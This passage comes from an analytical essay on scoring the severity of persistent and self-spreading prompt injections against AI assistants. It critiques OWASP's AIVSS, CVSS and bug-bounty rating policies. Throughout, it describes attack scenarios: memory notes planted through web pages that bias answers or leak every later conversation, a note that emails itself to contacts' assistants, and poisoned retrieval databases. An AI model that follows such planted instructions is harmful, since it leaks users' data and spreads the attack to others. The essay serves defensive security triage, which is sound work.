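| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for retrieval and answers | Natural language drives planning and tools | 1 | 1 |
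| Context | Uses none | Uses narrow signals, such as location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Non-Determinism | Fixed behaviour | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session only | Long-term memory across sessions | 1 | 1 |
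| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited changes of identity | Takes on roles or crosses between customers' accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-Modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 | 1 |
| Factor sum | | | | 7.5 | 6.5 |

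The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default. It considers the difference between a demonstration and a real attack negligible for agents, because many exploits are just text and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. This seems too strong for memory poisoning, where saves succeed or fail largely because of wording. Few confirmed attacks have followed the published demonstrations.

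The multiplier also includes likelihood in the score, whereas CVSS keeps it separate from the base score. This usually has little effect on the score of a bounty report, because the researcher normally has a working demonstration.

The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are absent or weak, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong, meaning tested and reliable in real use. The default is 1, so a vendor that wants a lower score has to show that its defences work.

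OWASP's scoring system requires a CVSS 4.0 score as its starting point and warns against using version 3.1. Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak and VMware's 8.2 for the Spring AI flaw are both version 3.1 scores, so neither can be used. Sonatype's 8.8 for the Spring AI flaw can be used because it is a version 4.0 score, but EchoLeak would need to be scored again.

### OWASP's memory example

In the memory example, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the database that a company's public relations agent uses for retrieval-augmented generation. The agent trusts the poisoned text and leaks internal company data. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.8, which is Medium, and the ten factors add up to 7.5. With the default multipliers, the calculation is:

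- Gap: 10 − 5.8 = 4.2
- Uplift: 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.0555
- Score: (5.8 + 3.0555) × 1 = 8.8555, which rounds to 8.9

The result is High, one tenth below Critical.

The attacker here is an employee who can already write to the database, which isn't typical of memory poisoning. An outsider who plants a note through a web page needs no privileges, which would raise the CVSS score. But the insider changes a store that the agent uses for everyone, while a poisoned personal memory normally affects one user.

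OWASP also seems to count the lasting effect more than once. It rates integrity loss as High because the agent's memory is "permanently corrupted", though CVSS's definition doesn't mention how long the change lasts. OWASP then gives the agent a full point for Persistence because the poisoned database affects every session.

It gives another full point for Self-Modification, on the grounds that the agent modifies its own knowledge through retrieval. That is hard to justify, because the rubric reserves a full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and retrieving a document involves none of these. With Self-Modification at 0, the score would be 8.4.

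### How much Persistence adds

Removing the Persistence point from the memory example also gives 8.4, because the factors have equal weight:

5.8 + 4.2 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 8.4481

Persistence adds half a point but doesn't change the band, which stays High. It matters more in the goal example, where an attacker uses prompt injection over many conversations to shift a long-running assistant's goal, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum of 10. With all ten factors the result is 7.1, or High. Without Persistence it is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 6.3, or Medium. This is the only one of OWASP's ten worked examples in which removing Persistence changes the band.

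Before rounding, and with the default multipliers, a full point on any factor adds 0.097 × (10 − CVSS):

| CVSS 4.0 score | Added by a full Persistence point |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.77 |
| 5.8 | 0.41 |
| 7.1 | 0.28 |
| 8.8 | 0.12 |
| 9.4 | 0.06 |

Persistence therefore adds least to the scores of the most serious findings. A false hotel preference gains more from the factor than continuing theft does. This is partly unavoidable on a scale that stops at 10, but it works against the main reason for caring about persistence, which is that a serious theft becomes worse when it continues for months.

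Even these figures overstate the factor's usual effect. An agent that remembers only the current session scores 0.5, and nearly every chatbot can do that, so the realistic comparison is between 1 for a chatbot with long-term memory and 0.5 for one without. Lowering the factor from 1 to 0.5 reduces the memory example's score from 8.9 to 8.7 and the goal example's from 7.1 to 6.7.

### Whether the factor describes the agent or the attack

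OWASP rates Persistence by how far the agent can retain memory, and an agent with long-term memory scores 1. A rater who applies this rubric literally would give a full point for Persistence to a single leak that saves nothing, as long as the assistant has a memory feature.

I can test this on the data-stealing note (variant B), the hotel note (variant A) and the one-time leak. I assume the assistant scores 1 each for Language and Persistence, 0.5 each for Autonomy, Tools, Context, Non-Determinism and Opacity, and 0 for everything else, which gives a factor sum of 4.5. These scores are my choices, but they fit a hosted assistant that saves notes and reads web pages with moderate safeguards. Each attack starts from its CVSS 4.0 score for Passive interaction, which is 5.3 for the hotel note and 7.1 for the other two.

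The hotel note then scores 7.4, and the data-stealing note and the one-time leak both score 8.4. Although AIVSS has a factor called Persistence, it gives the same score to an attack that steals one conversation and to one that steals every conversation until the user notices.

The problem is more general. If the factors describe the agent, then every finding in the same product has the same factor sum, as long as the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor are the same too. For this assistant, the formula reduces to:

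AIVSS = 4.365 + 0.5635 × CVSS

Any two findings then rank in the same order as their CVSS scores, and the gap between their scores shrinks by almost half. This is a poor result for a triager, who usually compares reports about one product. The factors are more useful to a company deciding which of its agents to worry about, because the same flaw can score differently in different agents.

OWASP's examples don't always follow its rubric, though. Persistence is 0 in the example of an attacker who impersonates someone in a deepfake call, because a single call requires no memory. It is 0.5 in the example about missing logs, because the gaps last until someone fixes the defect. Both scores describe the attack or the flaw, and OWASP's name for the uplift, "Vulnerability-Specific Score", supports reading the factors this way.

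A rater who follows the examples can give the one-time leak 0 for Persistence, which lowers its score to 8.1, against 8.4 for the data-stealing note. I think this is the better reading for bounty reports because it at least separates the two attacks. But raters who follow different parts of OWASP's document can disagree about the Persistence value, and the 0.3 difference doesn't change the severity band.

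Neither reading accounts for most of what a tester learns about a persistent injection. The rubric doesn't consider whether the user approved saving the memory, whether the user can see it, or whether deleting it works. A memory that expires after a week scores 1, the same as one that lasts forever.

That last point conflicts with OWASP's advice. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by shortening how long it keeps memories. Shorter retention would reduce the harm from a poisoned note, but it wouldn't lower the Persistence score unless memories stopped carrying over between sessions entirely. The rater could therefore credit the change only through the mitigation factor.

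### Scoring an injection that spreads

None of the ten factors measures whether an injection copies itself. The closest, Multi-Agent, measures how much an agent coordinates with other agents. An email assistant that works alone for one user scores 0 on this factor even if a hostile email can make it pass the injection to the user's colleagues' assistants, while an agent in a large network scores 1 even if the injection doesn't spread beyond it.

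A rater might still give variant C, the data-stealing note that also emails itself to the victim's contacts, a full Multi-Agent point. On the same assistant, that would raise its score from 8.4 to 8.6, which is still High. An injection that doesn't copy itself would get the same increase in a network of agents.

Spread can affect the result much more through the CVSS score. OWASP tells raters to assess the impact on other systems by considering everything the compromised agent can reach, including through its tools and its links to other agents. A rater who follows this advice might count the next victim's assistant as a separate system. That would raise Variant C's CVSS score from 7.1 to 8.4 and its AIVSS score to 9.1, which is Critical.

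| Finding | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, hotel note | 5.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 (High) |
| Variant B, continuing leak | 7.1 | 4.5 | 8.4 (High) |
| One-time leak, Persistence describes the agent | 7.1 | 4.5 | 8.4 (High) |
| One-time leak, Persistence describes the attack | 7.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 (High) |
| Variant C, next victim in the same system | 7.1 | 4.5 | 8.4 (High) |
| Variant C, with a full Multi-Agent point | 7.1 | 5.5 | 8.6 (High) |
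| Variant C, next victim's assistant a separate system | 8.4 | 4.5 | 9.1 (Critical) |

AIVSS inherits CVSS's unresolved disagreement over whether the next victim is a separate system, and OWASP's advice favours the answer that gives the higher score. That advice is reasonable for agents that send each other instructions inside one company. It is weaker when the agent can only email people outside, because being able to reach someone's assistant doesn't mean the attack will work on it. FIRST's rule that scorers count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve is a useful limit here.

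OWASP's example of cascading failures has limited relevance to spread. An attacker sends a crafted message to a customer service agent, which passes it to other agents and makes them fail, but those agents don't send new copies to further victims. The example's score rises from 7.1 under CVSS to 9.4 under AIVSS, and it would still be 9.1 without the Multi-Agent point.

### Why most findings end up High or Critical

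OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High, with none below 7.1. The scores are high partly because OWASP chose serious scenarios, but also because the formula makes it hard for any finding in a capable agent to score low.

The examples' factor sums range from 6.5 to 9.5. With a factor sum of 6.5 and the default multipliers, any finding with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more becomes High. With the memory example's factor sum of 7.5, every finding in that agent would have an AIVSS score of at least 7.3, too high for Medium or Low, unless it had some mitigation or only a theoretical exploit. Even a flaw with no impact would score 7.3, because the procedure has no exception for a CVSS score of zero.

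A vendor's triager would probably object to this, with some reason. The hotel note is a Medium finding on CVSS 4.0 but becomes High in an assistant with a fairly moderate factor sum, even though the note is the same and most of the increase comes from abilities the attack may not use. A rater can avoid some of this increase by scoring only the abilities the attack involves, as several of OWASP's examples do.

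The factors can also repeat what the CVSS score already reflects. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS impact is High because the agent can run code, and the agent then gets a full point for Tools for the same reason. Similarly, in the SQL injection example, if the agent can email the whole database to a competitor, a CVSS scorer can already rate the loss of confidentiality as High.

Unreliable behaviour both lowers and raises the score. OWASP rates the complexity of the goal-manipulation attack as High partly because it takes trial and error, which lowers the CVSS score. It then gives a full point for Non-Determinism because the model's responses vary widely, which raises the uplift. An unpredictable agent is harder to control after an attack succeeds, which could justify the extra point, but a triager reading only the final score couldn't tell whether a low success rate had raised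 or lowered it.

Mitigation can outweigh all of these factors. OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. Partial mitigation lowers Variant B from 8.4 to 6.9, which is Medium and below its CVSS score of 7.1. Strong mitigation would lower OWASP's tool misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, although its CVSS score is 9.4.

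A vendor scoring its own product could use this to argue for a lower severity band. The best rebuttal is a test in which an injection got past the defence. For example, if an injection bypassed a restriction on saving memories, the restriction wasn't reliably enforceable, and a vendor that still claims strong mitigation should have to explain why.

### OWASP's caveats and the evidence behind the numbers

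OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It says that AIVSS scores are ordinal: they rank findings, but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. It says raters should therefore compare severity bands, and shouldn't average scores across findings or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. They also shouldn't compare AIVSS scores directly with CVSS scores, even though both systems use the same band limits. OWASP asks readers to use the final AIVSS ranking, not the CVSS ranking, as the main guide to what to fix first.

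This advice weakens the case for using AIVSS to show the effect of persistence. In the memory example, the Persistence factor adds half a point within the High band, which by OWASP's own rule should not affect priority. The factor matters only when it moves a finding into another band, as in the goal example, and there the gap between 6.3 and 7.1 depends on other debatable choices. If the rater gave Self-Modification 0.5 instead of 1, the score would be 6.7, and the finding would be Medium even with Persistence at 1.

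The warning against averaging also applies to the formula, which adds up the factors, each with only three ordered levels, and divides by ten. This counts a step from session memory to long-term memory the same as a step from partial logs to no traceability, without evidence that the two add the same risk. The formula also gives no extra weight to Persistence, Context and Opacity, which OWASP lists as the high-impact factors for memory manipulation.

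OWASP presents some of its numbers as provisional. The designers agreed on the 0.67 minimum for the mitigation factor, and OWASP intends to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. OWASP gives no similar data for the 0.97 multiplier or the equal weights.

The main empirical support is a December 2025 survey in which AIVSS contributors ranked the ten risk categories. They ranked access control violations highest, memory manipulation in the upper middle, and cascading failures lower, perhaps because they saw cascading failures as a consequence of other failures. The average scores for the ten risks covered at most 31% of the available range. OWASP interprets this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but it could just as easily mean that respondents couldn't tell them apart well. Because the respondents had helped build the system, their answers are weak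 evidence that it works. The survey also compared whole categories, so it can't show whether persistence deserves a tenth of the factor sum.

For now, AIVSS is more useful as a set of questions about an agent than as a rating to put at the top of a bounty report. Microsoft rates AI flaws with its own table, and most valid reports to OpenAI's security bounty start from Bugcrowd's taxonomy, so neither has to accept an AIVSS score. A researcher who includes one should list the CVSS 4.0 vector, all ten factor scores and both multipliers. OWASP's written guidance makes these details optional, but its standard report format requires them. The researcher should also state whether Persistence describes the assistant or the attack, and give the score with and without that factor.

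## Whether persistence and spread should raise the rating by themselves

CVSS and AIVSS can give a one-time leak and a leak that continues for months almost the same score, and neither has an input for an injection that copies itself. Some raters think a rule should raise the score for persistence and spread by themselves, while others think these should matter only through the harm they cause.

### Four policies

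As of June 2026, Microsoft's severity table for AI systems still rated only the harm shown. Microsoft now also lists kinds of content issue that it may investigate but does not rate. The nearest entry covers false content intended to mislead the public, which is a poor fit for one user's hotel preference. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for CVSS 3.1 similarly says that scorers should count only the additional access, privileges or other negative outcome that a successful attack brings. The main advantage of rating only the harm shown is that a triager can check the rating against the evidence in the report. Persistence can still count, because a researcher whose saved note leaks data in ten later conversations can submit all ten.

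Another policy raises the rating by one level when the researcher has shown persistence or spread. None of the four vendors does this for prompt injection in its published rules, although Bugcrowd and the browser maker Mozilla do something similar for a kind of web flaw. The best argument for the policy is that a rating based on a test will usually be too low, because a researcher may test a note for a week while a victim may keep it for a year. A fixed increase is a crude correction, but researchers and triagers can predict it.

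CVSS 4.0 records such properties as labels that don't change the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Data Representations* describes a denial-of-service flaw in Junos OS, software for network equipment, that scores 8.7 with or without its Automatable, Recovery and Response Effort labels. Labels keep scores comparable and let customers decide what matters to them. An injection's persistence may matter a great deal to a hospital but not to a company that deletes its assistants' memories every night.

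Google treats lasting manipulation of a user's assistant as a separate class of finding, so a researcher doesn't have to argue that a false memory is a kind of theft. This approach might suit memory because of a distinction in Google's older rules for abuse reports. Those rules separated a vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature and needs protections around it. Users want an assistant to save notes, so the fault is the missing protection. But the class only determines whether the vendor accepts a report, and the vendor still has to rate the severity of each finding.

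### The precedent of cross-site scripting

Web security has dealt with a similar question for years in cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in other people's browsers as if it came from a website they trust. In reflected XSS, the script travels in a request, usually a link, and the site sends it straight back to the person who clicked. Wordfence's *How To Find XSS (Cross-Site Scripting) Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins and Themes* (2024) notes that the attacker generally has to trick each target into acting. In stored XSS, the attacker saves the script on the site, for example in a comment, and it runs for anyone who opens the page.

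Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (2021) appears to support raising the rating by one level. In version 1.10, which Bugcrowd has since revised, stored XSS that an ordinary user can aim at anyone starts at P2, or High, while reflected XSS against another person starts at P3, or Medium. The other entries make this look less like a reward for persistence:

| XSS entry in version 1.10 | Stored | Reflected |
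|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user can attack anyone | P2 | P3 |
| The script gets in through a forged request or a link | P3 | No separate entry |
| A privileged user gains more privileges | P3 | No separate entry |
| A privileged user gains none | P4 | No separate entry |
| Only the attacker's own session is affected | P5 | P5 |

If only the attacker is affected, stored XSS gets the same P5 as reflected XSS. If the attack requires a link or a forged request (a hostile page makes the victim's browser submit something to another site), stored XSS falls to P3, also the same as reflected XSS. Bugcrowd said it divided its XSS entries because the right priority depends on the attacker's and victim's privileges, and it gave no weight to duration in that explanation. The extra level for stored XSS therefore seems to reflect how many people the attacker can reach without tricking each of them.

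These ratings also partly reflect custom. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (2024) explains that its engineers considered impact, how often customers accepted each type of bug, and which types they commonly excluded. It describes the priorities as baselines that unusual impact can change.

Mozilla's *Severity Ratings* similarly lists stored XSS as an example of a critical flaw, but rates reflected XSS as critical only on a critical site and high elsewhere. It describes high-severity flaws as typically allowing the targeted compromise of "a small number of users", which again suggests that reach explains the difference. By contrast, Microsoft (2025) accepts stored and reflected XSS alike if the script can reach session tokens or cookies, and bases severity on the exposed data and the required user interaction.

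CVSS 3 did not systematically score stored XSS higher than reflected XSS. *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019) criticises FIRST's worked example of reflected XSS, a 2013 flaw in the database tool phpMyAdmin. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists that flaw at 6.1. It gives a stored XSS flaw in phpMyFAQ, a question-and-answer program, the same score and metric values. A reflected flaw fixed in the same phpMyFAQ release scored higher, at 6.5, because its scorer decided that it required no user interaction and caused some loss of availability. For another reflected flaw in that program, Intruder lists both 6.1 and 4.8, depending on whether the attacker needs high privileges. In these examples, scorers' disagreements over other metrics changed the score more than persistence did.

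CVSS 4.0 distinguishes stored from reflected XSS by user interaction, which is Passive for most stored XSS and Active for reflected XSS. If the only harm is a Low loss of confidentiality and integrity in the victim's browser, the stored attack scores 5.3 and the reflected one 5.1, which are both Medium.

### How far the comparison holds

A poisoned memory resembles stored XSS because the attacker's text stays in place and takes effect again without a new mistake by the victim. But a stored script is normally on a page many people open, and a poisoned memory is in one person's account. The attacker who planted the hotel note has to get each victim's assistant to read the hostile page, much as reflected XSS needs each victim to click.

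The closest entry in Bugcrowd's table to a persistent prompt injection is probably the stored script that gets in through a forged request or link. In both cases, someone else's page makes the victim's software save the hostile text. That entry starts at P3, so this precedent gives no increase for persistence.

The comparison with ordinary stored XSS fits shared memory much better. In the health-record agent that Sunil and colleagues attacked, one false note could affect every staff member who asked about the patient. A rater could reasonably follow Bugcrowd and rate such a flaw one level above an injection that poisons a single account.

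Comparing memory poisoning to a stored script may make it look milder than it is, for two reasons. A site owner can protect every later visitor by removing the script from the page once, but a vendor has to find poisoned notes in each account. A script also affects only victims who return to the page, while an assistant may load a note whatever its user asks. However, a script runs the same way every time, and a model may ignore the note.

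CVSS scores for XSS don't transfer directly to prompt injections either. FIRST's 2019 guide treats XSS as a change of scope because the victim's browser is under a different security authority from the site, whereas an assistant's memory belongs to the assistant. Without the change of scope, the phpMyAdmin flaw would score 5.4 instead of 6.1. Even for XSS, people disagree about where the harm occurs. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum post for the wiki software XWiki, a contributor objects to how FIRST's version 4.0 example scores a SharePoint flaw that lets an attacker act as the victim on the site. FIRST records no direct loss of confidentiality for the site and only a Low loss in the browser.

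### Counting the same harm twice

The simplest objection to raising the rating is that CVSS already counts the persistent change as a loss of integrity. Integrity covers the data a service uses, and FIRST's 2019 guide gives maliciously altered web content as an example. Altered content normally stays altered until someone restores it, so integrity losses usually persist for a while.

The objection is convincing for the hotel note. Its whole score of 4.3 in version 3.1 comes from the Low loss of integrity. If the assistant had given one biased answer and saved nothing, a scorer might have found no loss and scored it zero. Moving the note up to High because it persists would count the saved preference twice. OWASP's memory example has the same problem.

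The objection is weaker for the data-stealing note. Its saved text changes one entry and gets only a Low integrity loss, which barely changes the score. The serious harm comes later, when the attacker receives sixty conversations, and the integrity rating doesn't cover that loss of confidentiality.

A scorer can rate the confidentiality loss by everything the attacker obtains, so the note doesn't necessarily need an automatic increase. That method stops working only when the first conversation is already sensitive enough for High. CVSS has no higher value, so only a label or a written comment can show that the theft continues.

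### A foothold before any harm

Suppose a researcher has shown that a web page can save an instruction to memory, but the vendor has closed every known route for sending data out. Microsoft would probably treat this as influence over the output. The researcher could answer that an attacker who can leave instructions in someone's account already has something valuable.

Mozilla's moderate level includes flaws that give an attacker "additional information or positioning" for use with other flaws. Mozilla calls such a flaw a stepping stone if combining it with another could produce a high or critical attack. By that standard, a proven memory write deserves a rating before any theft, but not the rating of the theft it might lead to. CVSS gives a similar result, scoring the write alone at 4.3.

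Persistence strengthens this argument somewhat because a saved note can still be there when the second flaw appears. Suppose an attacker's page poisons ten accounts a day for 100 days, and then a change to the product makes data theft possible for a week, until the vendor fixes it. An ordinary injection could steal data only from the 70 people who came across the page that week. The saved notes could also steal data from the 1,000 earlier victims, if nobody had deleted the notes and the instruction still worked.

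That last condition limits the argument because the attacker has to word the note for a weakness that doesn't exist yet, unless the note tells the assistant to fetch new instructions, as in the attack Radware reported. A researcher can test for such a note. If the assistant keeps returning to a source the attacker controls, the attacker can already change its behaviour at will, and the foothold is worth more than one false preference.

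Rating only the harm shown also produces better evidence. If the assistant has any harmful ability, the researcher can usually show the saved note using it, and a report that stops at the save raises the question of why the researcher went no further. But this policy wrongly gives a proven save no rating when the researcher can't show more. Raising the rating one level for persistence or spread goes too far the other way, because it rates a harmless false preference as High.

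### Detection and clean-up

An injection will do more total harm if the victim can't see or remove it. Some raters count this as severity, while others think it only affects how soon someone should respond. Google's older reward grid put the victim's chance of discovering an attack under probability, and CVSS 4.0 treats Recovery as a label that doesn't change the score.

A base score, as FIRST defines it, leaves out anything that varies between users. A product's controls are the same for every user, so a scorer has good reason to consider whether the product shows the saved entry, asks before saving it, and actually removes it on request. How often a particular person checks her memories, or whether her employer monitors them, varies between users and belongs in the customer's own assessment.

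Clearing out the notes left over after a fix is mainly a matter of priority. Even for a Medium flaw, the vendor should search for them early and tell users what to look for, and a higher score wouldn't make the notes easier to find.

If persistence affects only priority, it can't affect the many rules that depend only on the score. The 2019 guide describes a 2007 payment card industry rule that required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A label can't change the result of a rule like that. The hotel note would fail it at 4.3 and pass it at 3.1, its score if the scorer rates attack complexity as High, no matter how long the note lasts. Bounty payments usually depend only on the score too. A vendor that adopts labels should therefore say what each one changes, for example that a note users can't delete triggers a search of stored memories within a fixed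 number of days.

### Harm to people who took no risk

In variant C, the first victim asked her assistant to read a stranger's page, but the next victim may only have received an email from a colleague. It seems worse to harm someone who did nothing unusual, and this is the main moral argument for raising the rating of an injection that spreads.

FIRST's 2019 CVSS guide says that when a web server crashes, the effect on users is secondary and doesn't change the scope, because "users are not considered components". By that reasoning, reaching more people doesn't by itself make a flaw more severe.

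If the later victims' assistants read incoming mail without being asked, a scorer can still set the CVSS user interaction metric to None, which raises the version 4.0 score from 7.1 to 8.8. But the same score would apply if the attacker had emailed those people directly. The increase comes from the email route, so an injection that used it without copying itself should get the same increase.

Copying makes an injection more severe if it reaches people the attacker couldn't. A company might block its assistant from acting on mail from outside, or warn staff about unknown senders. A copy sent by a colleague's assistant comes from inside and may get past both protections. A researcher who shows this has found a bypass, which is much better evidence for a higher rating than the copying itself. The test needs only two mailboxes in one organisation and one outside it, all under the researcher's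 control.

XSS can also spread. According to vuln.today, a stored XSS flaw on Twitter in 2010 let attackers create a worm. Users who moved the mouse over a malicious tweet automatically retweeted it to their followers. Bugcrowd's 2021 table has no separate entry for XSS that copies itself, so a stored flaw that an ordinary user can aim at anyone is P2 whether or not someone has written a worm for it. This makes sense for XSS because another attacker could write the worm later. It makes less sense for an assistant that can't send messages, since no wording would make the injection spread. The relevant property is the assistant's ability to pass text on, and the researcher should report it even if the demonstration doesn't use it.

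### Inflated reports

Bounty programmes have a financial reason to be wary of automatic increases. On Microsoft's consumer Copilot bounty, raising a rating one level from Important doubles the maximum reward to $8,000, and raising it one level from Moderate quadruples the maximum. If persistence alone earned that increase, almost everyone reporting a vulnerability in an assistant with memory would claim it, since they would only have to get one sentence saved.

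Programmes already have some defences against this. Google requires researchers to verify their reports and show a clear threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Bugcrowd rates stored XSS against oneself as P5, which shows how to handle a persistent effect with no victim. A vendor that raised ratings for persistence could require researchers to show that someone else's text caused the save and that the effect appears in a new conversation without the original document, and to report results for a stated number of attempts. Barlow argues that programmes should reward the severity, repeatability and real-world exposure of a harmful outcome, and not the cleverness of the attack. Her argument is about harmful model output, but it also applies here.

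These conditions filter out false claims of persistence but not true, trivial ones, such as reports of a hundred different web pages that each plant a harmless preference. Duplicate rules can handle those. The risk of inflated reports is therefore a reason to set a standard of proof, but not on its own a reason to reject the policy.

Rating inflation is a more serious objection for prompt injection on Bugcrowd, where the baseline may leave no room for an increase. Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* introduced prompt injection as P1, the highest priority, and included jailbreaks in its description. If every injection starts at the top, persistence can't raise the rating, and the triager has to decide how far to lower it. Programmes with baselines like this need reasons to lower a rating, such as an effect that ends with the conversation.

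A higher reward for spread could also encourage tests that reach people who haven't agreed to take part. A programme that pays more for spread should accept a transfer between two test accounts as full proof and pay nothing extra for a longer chain.

### The policies applied to the three variants

The table applies each policy to the hotel note (A), the data-stealing note (B) and the note that also emails itself to contacts (C), with the one-time leak for comparison. The scores are from CVSS 4.0 with user interaction set to Passive, and the next victim in C counts as part of the same system.

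| Finding | Only the harm shown | One level up | Labels | Class of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time leak | High (7.1) | High | High (7.1) | Outside the class; rated as theft |
| Variant A | Medium (5.3); no severity on Microsoft's AI table | High | Medium (5.3), Recovery: User | Accepted; up to $5,000 at Google |
| Variant B | High (7.1) | Critical | High (7.1), Recovery: User | Accepted; up to $15,000 at Google as theft |
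| Variant C | High (7.1) | Critical | High (7.1), Recovery: User, and Automatable if assistants read mail unprompted | No class for spread; probably the same as B |

The policies differ most on variant A, which can get no severity, Medium or High, and much of the difference is over whether the finding is valid at all. A separate class solves this more directly than a higher score does, because the vendor accepts the report without rating a false preference as highly as theft. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the most serious of the programme's eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. A false memory with a serious effect could qualify there, so the separate class doesn't have to limit its rating.

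Every policy accepts the report for variant B, and the only question is whether to rate it High or Critical. Google's approach again avoids a low cap, because one panel reviews each report and pays the highest reward available across its tables for security and abuse. A one-level increase would give variant B the Critical rating that Microsoft reserves for attacks needing no action by the victim. That seems too high for an attack that starts with her request to summarise a page, unless the tests showed that she couldn't find or remove the note.

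Variant C gets the same rating as variant B under every policy. Raising the rating once for persistence already takes B to Critical, so a second increase for spread has no effect. Only the Automatable label separates the two, and that label would also apply to an attack that someone sent out with a script. A rule that raises the rating once for either persistence or spread therefore doesn't distinguish C, the worst of the three findings, from B.

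### Why persistence and spread need different answers

Persistence multiplies the harm to each victim, and spread multiplies the number of victims. Suppose a note leaks every conversation, and each victim has 60 conversations before deleting it. Variant B leaks 60 conversations from one person, while the one-time leak exposes only one. If variant C stops spreading after reaching five people, as in the earlier example with 20 contacts, the attacker gets 300 conversations. With 40 contacts and about 290 victims after ten rounds, he gets about 17,400.

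Persistence and spread also have different limits. Persistence can at most compromise one account completely, and the researcher can measure most of what matters using a test account. Those results can go into the impact ratings, so raising the rating for persistence itself adds little except a risk of double counting. The main exception is shared memory, because one saved note harms many users and the XSS precedent applies.

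The size of an outbreak depends on usage figures that the researcher can't measure and that can change while the flaw stays the same. This is a good reason to keep spread out of a public CVSS base score, which has to suit every organisation running the software.

This reason is weaker for an assistant that runs only on its vendor's servers, because the vendor has a single environment to judge and can estimate whether an outbreak would grow there. If it would, the vendor has grounds to rate variant C as Critical internally, even if the harm to each victim is only High. If it wouldn't, the vendor could leave the rating at High and check again when it adds a feature that lets the assistant read or send messages, or when many more customers turn on such a feature.
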